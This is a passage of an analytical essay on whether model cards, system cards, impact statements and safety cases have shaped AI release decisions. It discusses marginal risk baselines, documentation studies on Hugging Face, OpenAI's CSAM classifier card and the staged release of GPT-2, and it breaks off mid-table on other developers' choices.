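# Impact statements and model cards as reasons for releasing AI models

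## What it means to justify the release of an AI model

When developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models release a major model, they commonly publish a document describing what it can do, where it fails and what harm it might cause. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early form of this document, a model card of one or two pages for every released model. By 2026 the leading developers were publishing much longer reports. Some of these contain an explicit argument that the model is safe enough to release, and California and the European Union now require some developers to produce release reports. Such documents inform people who use a model, but having to write down its dangers might also lead a developer to delay the release, offer the model to fewer people or withhold it. Whether this has ever happened depends on what a release is, what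 a given document is for, and what would count as evidence that it changed anything.

### Models and the ways to release them

A trained model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers. Deep learning, the method behind current systems, passes data through layers of connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, calls these connection strengths by their common name, weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for a purpose its developer never intended.

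Release means making a model available outside the organisation that built it. Many documents instead use the term "deployment", which also covers use by the developer's own staff. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the release options on a scale from full secrecy to full openness. The main options differ in what outsiders receive and what the developer can later take back.

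| Option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Nothing is out, so every other option remains |
| Hosted access | A website or app that returns answers to requests | Access, for one user or for everyone |
| Access through an application programming interface (API) | A connection that lets other companies' software query the model, sometimes with limited further training | Access, for one user or for everyone |
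| Downloadable weights | The model itself, to run on their own machines | Nothing that someone has already downloaded |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | Nothing that someone has already downloaded |

A developer can restrict any option in the table short of full openness to approved users. It can also release in stages, moving from a few users to many or from smaller versions to larger ones, with time in between to study the effects. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI co-wrote. A staged release can fail if the weights leak. According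 to Solaiman, this happened to Stability AI in 2022, 12 days after it began hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, improve a safeguard or discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads. Releasing open weights, meaning weights that anyone may download, therefore cannot be reversed, though a developer can still open a closed model later. Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because withdrawing access does not undo what users have already made with the model, including any smaller model they have trained on its answers, a technique called distillation.

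A developer arguing for hosted release can count on making corrections later, but one arguing for open weights has to account for whatever strangers might turn the model into, since a few steps of further training can often remove its refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could produce, and to set a lower threshold for dangerous ability than they would for a hosted model.

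### Describing, warning and justifying

Suppose a company has built a model that answers medical questions. "It gives the correct diagnosis in 81 of 100 test cases" is a description of the model, and "Do not use it for children" is a warning to users. "Releasing it is acceptable, because doctors will check every answer and the remaining errors are rarer than those of the system it replaces" is an argument for release. Such an argument needs descriptions and warnings, but it adds a standard of acceptability and a reason to think the model meets it. A developer can publish many accurate test results without giving that reason.

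Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to report how well a model performs, for which groups of people, and for which uses its makers intended it. They also included an entry for unsuitable uses, patterned after the warning labels on food and toys. Their proposal assumes that the model is released, and the card helps other people decide whether to adopt it. The format does not require the developer to explain why it released the model at all.

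A system card is a longer report that covers a model and its safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define system cards as descriptions of the properties and risk profile of AI systems, and observe that companies use "model card" and "system card" almost interchangeably. Some developers go beyond description. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that Anthropic's cards report safety tests aligned with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on dangerous capabilities. A card that compares results with limits the developer set beforehand contains most of what an argument for release requires.

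An impact statement describes the expected effects of a piece of research, a model or a project before it goes ahead, so it may concern a model that does not yet exist and has no test results. It can give a reason to stop, if its authors predict serious harm, or part of a justification for going ahead, if they predict modest harm and large benefits.

Only the safety case has justification as its whole purpose. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The United Kingdom introduced the form for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the conclusion must be about the outcome, so it is not enough to show that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests. Many statements that resemble justifications don't meet this condition. For example,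 "we tested the model extensively" reports an activity but not whether the results were good enough.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that justifications in other safety-critical industries often also show that the operator could not reasonably reduce the risk any further. They also doubt that safety cases suit AI, since an argument about known hazards cannot rule out unknown ones and may create false confidence.

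### Absolute and marginal risk

An argument that a release is acceptable has to say how large the risk is, and developers measure it in two ways. Absolute risk is the total amount of risk. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk of a release = risk with the release − risk without it

The second term, the baseline, is what people can already do with existing models and tools. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability, but comparing two models can be informative without such data.

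A hypothetical example shows how much the two measures can differ. A developer tests its new model on 100 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and the model answers 66 correctly. The developer had decided beforehand that any model scoring above 60 would be too dangerous to release as open weights. A rival's model, which anyone can already download, scores 65, and untrained people with a search engine score 30.

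On the absolute measure the result opposes release, because 66 is above 60. Compared with the rival's model, the release adds a single point to what people can already obtain, and the same result supports it. If the developer takes the search engine as its baseline, the release adds 36 points and marginal risk counts against it as well. The score is the same in all three readings. (It is also a measure of ability, and the developer needs a further assumption to get from ability to risk.)

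Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. A reader could conclude from these results either that the release would add little or that a model nearly as capable in these areas as the best available would soon be released and could not be recalled.

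The marginal risk a developer reports therefore depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several in use: human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Developers do not always specify which they mean. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent on whether the baseline includes modern AI. A baseline that moves with the market can hide a large total increase in ability. If ten developers in turn each release a model two points better than the best one available, each can report a small marginal risk, while the ability open to everyone rises by twenty points.

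Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for making claims about the risks of open models more exact. An analyst using it names the threat, establishes the existing risk and defences, presents evidence of the risk that open models add, judges how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. They applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Their own preliminary assessment was that the open models of early 2024 added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but considerable risk in the making of fake sexual images of real people.

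They also warn that the framework is not a complete method for making release decisions. It does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. A low marginal risk removes one objection to a release, but the developer still has to give a reason in favour of it.

### How disclosure could change a decision

A document could alter a release in three ways: the developer notices a problem while writing it, the developer takes more care because it expects outsiders to read it, or readers respond after publication. To establish any of these, one must show that the document, or at least the work of writing it, came before the decision; that the developer then delayed, narrowed or refused the release; and that nothing else explains the change. The last condition is the hardest to meet because developers also postpone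 models over faults, costs, a shortage of computing power or a rival's timetable, and they seldom publish the reason.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that writing a model card would itself help developers find problems, since breaking results down by sex or skin type may reveal errors that an overall average hides. This depends on someone doing the work, and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a study of model cards on the code- and model-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, found that even developers who adopted the format voluntarily commonly skipped its ethical sections. Good evidence that writing the document affected a release would be a draft that predates the decision, a problem first noticed during drafting, and a change to the release that addresses it. Testing could also explain such a change. If a team would have run a safety test with alarming results anyway,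 the test changed the decision and the document only recorded it.

An impact statement or model card could affect a release decision before anyone reads it. A company that expects customers, journalists and regulators to see a bad result has a motive to fix the fault before publishing, but also a motive to soften the wording. Brundage and colleagues point out that organisations naturally present themselves in a good light, and that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Direct proof that the expectation of readers led a company to hold a model back would have to come from internal records or testimony in which staff gave the coming publication as their reason. It would be weaker evidence if developers released models more cautiously once they knew they had to publish, because the models might simply have become more dangerous, or a new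 law might have punished careless releases directly. Both explanations would have to be ruled out.

Readers can act on a disclosure only if they take it seriously. Mitchell and colleagues imagined organisations using model cards to decide what to adopt, policymakers learning from them how systems fail, and people harmed by a model using them to seek a remedy. But *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews in which experts observed that people often dismiss information about ethical risks, and one analyst said that relying on a card alone would be a quick way to lose a job. Convincing evidence that a document influenced a release would be an objection based on something it disclosed, followed by a restriction, a postponed stage or a withdrawal. If an accident or a newspaper investigation came in between, that event may have prompted the response instead.

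Reversibility matters most for this last route. Readers who object to a hosted model can still get it restricted or withdrawn. Once a developer has released a model's weights, objections come too late for that model, so readers have a chance to affect the outcome only if the report is published before the weights, as a staged release allows.

A document that a developer wrote after deciding to release a model cannot have influenced that decision, though it may influence the next stage of the release, the next model or another company's choice. The dates needed to tell which came first are often missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found only seven developers that reported the stages of a model's release, such as internal use, trials with trusted testers and general availability. Developers also usually publish their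 reports together with the models, so the public record mostly covers models that were released. If a developer withheld a model because of a draft report, there may be no public document showing it.

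## Model cards since 2018: what they contain and how developers fill them in

The model card began as a response to faults discovered only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues argued that people who bought these systems or built on them could not have known this in advance, because the developers supplied little or no documentation.

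The idea for model cards came from older industries such as electronics, where manufacturers publish datasheets that show how each component performs under different test conditions. By 2018, several groups of researchers had adapted the idea to the data sets that models learn from, in documents called datasheets, nutrition labels and data statements. A model card describes the finished model in a similar way, and a developer can publish it alongside a document about the data.

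### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for a model card and left developers free to adapt them. They listed the card's readers separately, so the pairing of sections with readers here is approximate.

| Section | What the developer writes | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions | Everyone, including readers looking for conflicts of interest |
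| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Organisations deciding whether to adopt the model |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Software developers and policymakers |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, why it chose those measures, and how uncertain they are | Specialists comparing models |
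| Evaluation data | Which data the developer tested on, why, and how it prepared them | Researchers who want to repeat the tests |
| Training data | The same for the training data or, if those are secret, at least how they divide between groups | Specialists tracing the source of a bias |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Policymakers and people the model affects |
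| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, safeguards and especially troubling uses | Policymakers and people the model affects |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, further tests to run, and advice on use | Adopters and researchers |

In the intended use section of a model card, the developer names the tasks and users it had in mind, then lists uses that are out of scope, including related tasks that people might be tempted to try. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample warning that restricts a model to black-and-white images and directs users to the same research group's model for colour images.

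Developers decide how broadly to define a model's intended use, and a broader definition leaves fewer uses outside it. The intended use is easy to define for a model that identifies plants in one region, but much harder for a general-purpose language model such as GPT-2, for which OpenAI published a model card in 2019, because such a model has thousands of possible uses. A warning against other uses is also not binding by itself, and once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can enforce it only through the licence.

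In the caveats and recommendations section, the developer can admit what it does not know, note any relevant groups missing from the test data, and list further tests that the results suggested. One of the paper's two sample cards covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity. It lists as a caveat that the artificial test sentences represent only a small set of very specific comments.

### Results for groups and combinations of groups

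In medicine, an overall result can hide harm to one group. Trials with only male participants, for example, led to women receiving overdoses. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered researchers to break down clinical trial results by groups such as age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the same breakdown for models, along with results for combinations of groups, which they call intersectional results.

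An invented example shows why combinations matter. A developer tests a face-analysis model on 400 photographs, 100 from each of four groups, and counts the errors:

| | Younger | Older | Error rate by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 15 | 5 | 10% |
| Men | 5 | 15 | 10% |
| Error rate by age | 10% | 10% | 10% overall |

A model can make three times as many errors on younger women and older men as on everyone else, even when separate breakdowns by sex and age show no differences. A court missed a similar pattern in 1976, when it rejected a lawsuit by Emma DeGraffenreid and others who claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that the company had hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white women, and the Black factory workers were all men.

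The paper's other sample card describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its developers, at Google and the University of Toronto, trained and tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures in which annotators had labelled each face as male or female and young or old, judging by appearance. The card contains four error rates:

- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
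- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

At the cut-off score the developers used, all four error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14, or 4 to 14 errors in every 100 cases. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so when the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong more often. Men also had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their smiles. Someone who saw only one overall figure would not see these differences and might reasonably put the detector in any photo app.

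In the body of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might be unsuitable for a diverse audience. They thought it would be most useful where finding smiles matters more than confirming their absence, as in an app that collects "fun moments". The card itself has charts of the error rates and a note that the model is particularly for younger audiences, but its written caveats concern missing data on race and skin type and the division of gender into two categories. They mention neither fault, so a reader who has only the card must work out the problem with older men from the charts. Even in an example meant to demonstrate the format, a developer could report a fault accurately without saying what follows from it.

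The toxicity card compares two versions of a model that Jigsaw offers to websites through its Perspective API. Researchers tested the model by filling the same template sentences with different identity terms, so any difference in scores must come from the term. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", but the fifth treated identity terms far more evenly.

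The Perspective team corrected its model after learning of a bias, but the model card did not cause the correction. Some users had encountered the bias after the first version's release, and the team had described its repairs before the sample card appeared. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that teams might find such biases earlier if every launch came with a card. This is plausible, because completing the card would require testing the model by group before launch, but their example cannot confirm it.

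### Where a reason for release would go

Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to consider whether to release a model, but treated that decision as separate from the card. According to the paper's closing discussion, a card accompanies a model once a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits of using or releasing it outweigh the foreseeable risks. None of the card's nine sections covers who carried out that review, what they weighed, or what result would have led them to withhold the model.

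The section of a model card on ethical considerations comes closest to covering the risks of a release. Its prompts cover whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could inform decisions about matters such as health or safety, what the developer did to reduce risks, and which known uses are especially fraught. The developer should also try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Full answers would give a reader most of what they need to judge the risks.

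Justifying a release requires more than the model card template covers. The template has no prompt for the benefits that would be weighed against the risks. Developers also don't have to compare ways of releasing the model, such as hosting it or publishing its weights, or state the level of risk they would refuse to accept. If they cannot determine the risks, the guidance is to note that the risks were considered but remain unknown. A developer can therefore complete the section honestly without answering the most important question about the release.

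The ethical considerations sections of the two sample cards contain even less. The smile detector's card states only that the faces belong to public figures and that the developers inferred nothing new about them. The toxicity card lists values that guide the Perspective team, such as privacy and inclusivity, and explains that the model ignores a user's history for privacy reasons. Neither card weighs harms against benefits. A developer could use this section to argue for a release, and could mention a review by an outside board, which the paper suggests as an option, but the argument would be the developer's own addition to the format.

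Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, so they recommended combining cards with outside audits and with testing by people who try to make the model fail.

### How developers filled in cards on Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence on actual cards comes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them (43%). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

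To see what the cards contained, the researchers searched each one for keywords that mark a section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. They did this for all the cards and again for those of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
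| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had trained the model, which helps others to reproduce or adapt it. Fewer than one in five discussed its limitations, and the share of cards with a limitations section was falling. Evaluation sections tended to give overall results for a whole test set, so they often lacked the breakdown by group, the feature that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most.

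Even when a card includes a section, that section may contain little. Only 30.1% of limitations sections covered limits of the data, or about one in twenty of all cards. Among the most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a notice that the model is not meant for production use. Sections on use mostly described what the model was for, and 8.1% covered misuse or unsuitable uses.

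These figures describe the site shortly before ChatGPT appeared, when many of the models were small research projects by individuals, so they are a poor guide to how a large company documents its main product. They do show that when a template is available to everyone and nobody checks the result, developers fill in the parts that are easy to complete and useful to their peers.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. A Hugging Face employee, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged almost 600 words. The team uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a control, they followed 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They then estimated the effect as a difference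 between two changes:

effect of a card = change in downloads with a new card − change in downloads without one

Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch and by 2.4% for the control group, so the cards made no visible difference. Downloads rose by 29.0% for the 16 models in the second batch (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second upload, and the control models went through it too. With so few models in each batch, a few that happened to become popular could account for the difference. The experiment is therefore only limited evidence that a good card attracts users.

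Even firm evidence of an increase in downloads would not show whether users had read the limitations or chosen a more suitable model. A card that discouraged a bad use might lower downloads. The experiment could not test whether cards affect release decisions, since the models were already public and someone other than their developers wrote the cards. If anything, the result suggests a commercial reason to publish a card, because it makes a model more attractive.

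These data bear only indirectly on whether filling in a card makes developers reflect on ethics. Liang and colleagues cite a Hugging Face user study in which the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. This might mean that those sections force people to think, or only that developers lack the information and give up, which would fit the low completion rates. The evidence is clearer for the environmental impact sections, about 85% of which appear to come from automatic model-building tools that insert standard text and the model's estimated emissions. A developer may learn something from the estimate, but did not have to think about anything to fill in the section.

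A later study of 61,665 model cards, cited in *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), found that only 16.8% had an ethics section.

### Information outside the card

When a section of a model card is empty, the developer may have published the information elsewhere. Xu and colleagues examined 26 models that write code, from 10 publishers, using documents they collected in August 2026. They looked for evidence on 20 matters of ethical sourcing, including whether programmers had consented to the use of their code, whether the people who prepared the data earned fair wages, and how much energy training consumed. Unlike indexes that score whole companies on transparency, their audit followed the links from each model's card to papers, data set descriptions and code repositories.

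A language model scored each document from 0 to 5 on each matter, according to how specific and checkable its information was. A passing mention earned one point, and a full score required something an outsider could verify, such as a figure or a named document. The model's scores exactly matched those of human annotators in about three quarters of cases. The scale measures disclosure, not conduct, so a company that precisely documented very low wages could score 5.

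On the cards alone, the models averaged 1.77, and 55% of the scores were zero. When the researchers included the linked documents, the average rose to 2.82. Hugging Face's standard field for emissions, for instance, was empty on all 26 cards, but some of the figures were published elsewhere. The technical paper for OLMo 2 7B puts the energy for the main phase of training at 131 megawatt-hours and emissions at about 52 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The earlier Hugging Face study looked only at the cards, so its low completion rates may overstate how much developers withheld.

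Reading the documents that model cards link to can reverse a trend. When the researchers compared successive releases in the same family, the cards alone showed 14 large declines in disclosure and 7 large improvements. With the linked documents included, they counted 7 declines and 16 improvements. But one linked paper may cover several versions of a model, so a reader can easily credit a new release with a test that the developer ran on an older one. That mistake could be serious for anyone trying to establish what a developer knew when it released a particular model.

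No card contained anything about fair wages. The linked documents had nothing on fair wages for 73% of the models and nothing on working conditions for 85%. Scores varied much more between model families than within them, which suggests that documentation depends more on a publisher's habits than on the particular model.

Readers also need to know how a developer obtained a test score before relying on it. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside group had both published a result for the same test, the outside group supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did.

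Readers can also rarely compare results from different sources. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported results for the same pair, these differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. These are averages over a very large collection, and a score may be sound even if its settings are missing. Still, when an argument for releasing a model relies on one benchmark score, usually no second party has published a score for that model on that benchmark.

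Reuel and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" to make such gaps visible. Software collects results from existing databases, traces each score to the exact part of the test that produced it, and flags missing settings and conflicting results. For example, "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" becomes a statement about the model's accuracy on the advanced part of one 500-question version of that benchmark. The researchers chose automatic collection because earlier forms and checklists create extra work and had not been widely adopted. This makes evaluation cards easier to produce than model cards, but it removes the writing process that might have led a developer to notice a problem before release.

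### A card for a child-safety classifier

In November 2026 model cards reached a field that had resisted them, the detection of previously unidentified child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Online platforms find this material with classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that these classifiers lacked even basic documentation. They gave a largely economic explanation. Hundreds of providers of general-purpose models competed for software developers' attention, and those that documented their models won trust. But there were fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material, and no vendor wanted to be the first to publish imperfect results with nothing to compare them to.

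They also reported that organisations routinely gave up on child-safety tools because they could not evaluate them, and that a lack of technical information had halted several child-safety programmes in the European Union. Publishing a model card could therefore help to spread a model rather than restrict its use.

The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with its own CSAM classifier on 16 November has sections on intended uses, known limitations and performance by demographic group, much as the 2018 template proposed. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original proposal, assessed the card a week later in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*. They highlighted that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3%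 for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often as images of children in the other groups.

An overall score could easily have hidden this. If one test image in ten carried the tag and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, its overall detection rate would be about 84%, close to the figures for the other groups. With the breakdown, an organisation can send more images to human reviewers or add a second tool, but it cannot tell whether a competing classifier would do better, because the competitors have not published such figures.

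The card includes other unwelcome information. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an announcement from a maker of free online-safety software, OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that it has not tested the classifier on video. OpenAI also explains why precision, the share of flagged images that really are abuse material, can be very different on a live platform than in a test. The rarity of abuse images alone can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If half the images in a test show abuse, almost 99% of its flags are correct. If only one image in 10,000 on a platform shows abuse, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, and human reviewers have to sort through the false ones.

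The praise for OpenAI's card came partly from someone with a stake in the launch. Camille François, who co-wrote both the April appeal and the November assessment, is president of ROOST, a partner in the launch. The detection rates come from OpenAI, and the assessment did not include a new test of the classifier.

The card does not appear to have affected the release. OpenAI published it on the day it launched the classifier, so the gap in detection did not prevent the launch. Going ahead was arguably reasonable, because a platform with no classifier can only recognise abuse images that someone has already identified. OpenAI restricted access to organisations that apply and are approved, but ROOST attributes this to the sensitivity of the material. An approved organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Other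 free tools of this kind have the same condition, though their makers published no model cards.

OpenAI's card also has a section headed "How we selected the launch classifier", which has no equivalent in the 2018 template. The heading is about which classifier to launch, not whether to launch one. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate why detection is worse for Black children and to show improvement. They did not call for the company to withdraw the classifier or limit it further, so any effect of the disclosure would have to appear in a later version.

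## Published arguments over releasing language models, 2019 to 2021

A model card had no section for the developer's reasons for releasing a model. In 2019 OpenAI published its reasons separately, in blog posts and a long report on GPT-2, a language model that it released in four steps over nine months. Other developers building similar models had to decide whether to follow OpenAI's schedule, and several published their reasons too.

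### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence into a page of coherent prose, though this usually took a few tries. OpenAI announced the model in a February 2019 blog post, *Better language models and their implications*, but released only the smallest of four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and send spam. People could already do all of this by hand, but the model might make it much cheaper.

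OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped a delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In its February post, OpenAI set no standard for the larger versions to meet. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, the company moved from withholding the full model to what it called a staged release.

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI's initial figures for the three smaller versions were slightly lower than those in the table.

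| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about the next step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It would discuss its strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | It hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to release more |
| August | 774 million | It planned to release the last version in a few months, unless a research partner's findings or malicious use changed its mind |
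| November | 1.5 billion | This was the final release |

In May OpenAI also listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others might publish something similar, what uses had appeared so far, and how much demand there was for beneficial ones. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many groups could already train an equivalent model. But it did not say how much each factor counted, so a reader could not have used the list to predict the next decision.

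The August announcement contained more evidence, much of it unfavourable to release. In one survey, 72% of people judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It also estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful, while existing detectors had accuracies in the low to mid-90s. In the same post, OpenAI released a model twice the size of the previous one. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

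### The case for releasing the largest version

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version on 5 November with a short list of findings. The longer account is by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, most of whom worked at the company. Neither text is a formal argument, but together they support this one:

1. People had found good uses for the smaller versions, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar, and a larger version should have more.
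2. Readers found the largest version's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public.
3. Nine months of monitoring had turned up no strong evidence of misuse.
4. Other groups could build a comparable model whether or not OpenAI released this one.
5. Researchers trying to detect machine-written text would benefit from having the model.

If all five hold, the release does some good and adds little harm.

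The evidence for the second step came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. OpenAI had each of the three larger versions write 300 news stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The last increase, of 0.19 points, was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said this result made it more inclined to release the largest version.

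Kreps and McCain were more guarded. They expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, and they noticed that the largest version's best stories were better. Nineteen readers gave it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next version down. The average matters most to someone who floods the internet with unread text, but a propagandist who picks out the most convincing stories cares about the best ones. (In an earlier survey that used hand-picked stories, however, people found the two largest versions about equally credible.)

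This is an argument about marginal risk, and OpenAI had created the baseline by releasing the 774-million-parameter version in August. Measured from the version that was public before August, the increase is 0.84 points, more than four times the increase measured from the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI did not publish a limit on the total increase it would accept across the stages.

The absence of misuse also favoured release, though less strongly than it may seem. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They monitored public forums and found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code for it. This is reasonable evidence about the first two groups but poor evidence about the third, which does not plan in public.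 Solaiman and colleagues also mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. In addition, the monitoring could not show how people would use a version they did not yet have.

Two findings counted against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models produced propaganda that was consistent with each ideology and used its vocabulary. In a small test, an existing detector recognised far less of this text than of GPT-2's ordinary output. But it almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated, so the researchers thought that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same account would justify suspicion.

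The other unfavourable finding was that OpenAI's best detector identified the largest version's text only about 95% of the time, well short of the standard the company had described in August. If 1% of the articles on a website are machine-written, a detector that classifies 95% of both kinds correctly wrongly flags about five human-written articles for each machine-written one it catches. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about one for every ten it catches. OpenAI agreed that 95% was too low for a detector to be used alone. Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that large platforms mostly catch abuse by other signs, such as many accounts posting from one address.

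In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings could change its plan. The Middlebury study, which came from a partner, reported an unfavourable finding, but OpenAI went ahead with the plan. OpenAI may have considered the study and judged it less important than the other evidence, but it did not publish any such assessment. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and called for better methods.

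OpenAI also published a model card for GPT-2, based on the 2018 template, which described the model's biases and gave advice on using it. The company had tested the two largest versions with prompts about gender, race, religion and language, and found, for instance, that GPT-2 tended to associate the word "criminal" with men. It found no significant difference between the two versions in gender, racial or religious bias. The card described faults in a model that users could already download. OpenAI made its argument for release in the blog posts and the report.

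### How other developers justified their choices

The fullest account of how other developers responded is by Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers from 2019 to 2021. The main cases were these:

| Model and developer | Decision in 2019 | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-2-style model, Hugging Face | Kept back the large version in May | It would wait until OpenAI released one of that size |
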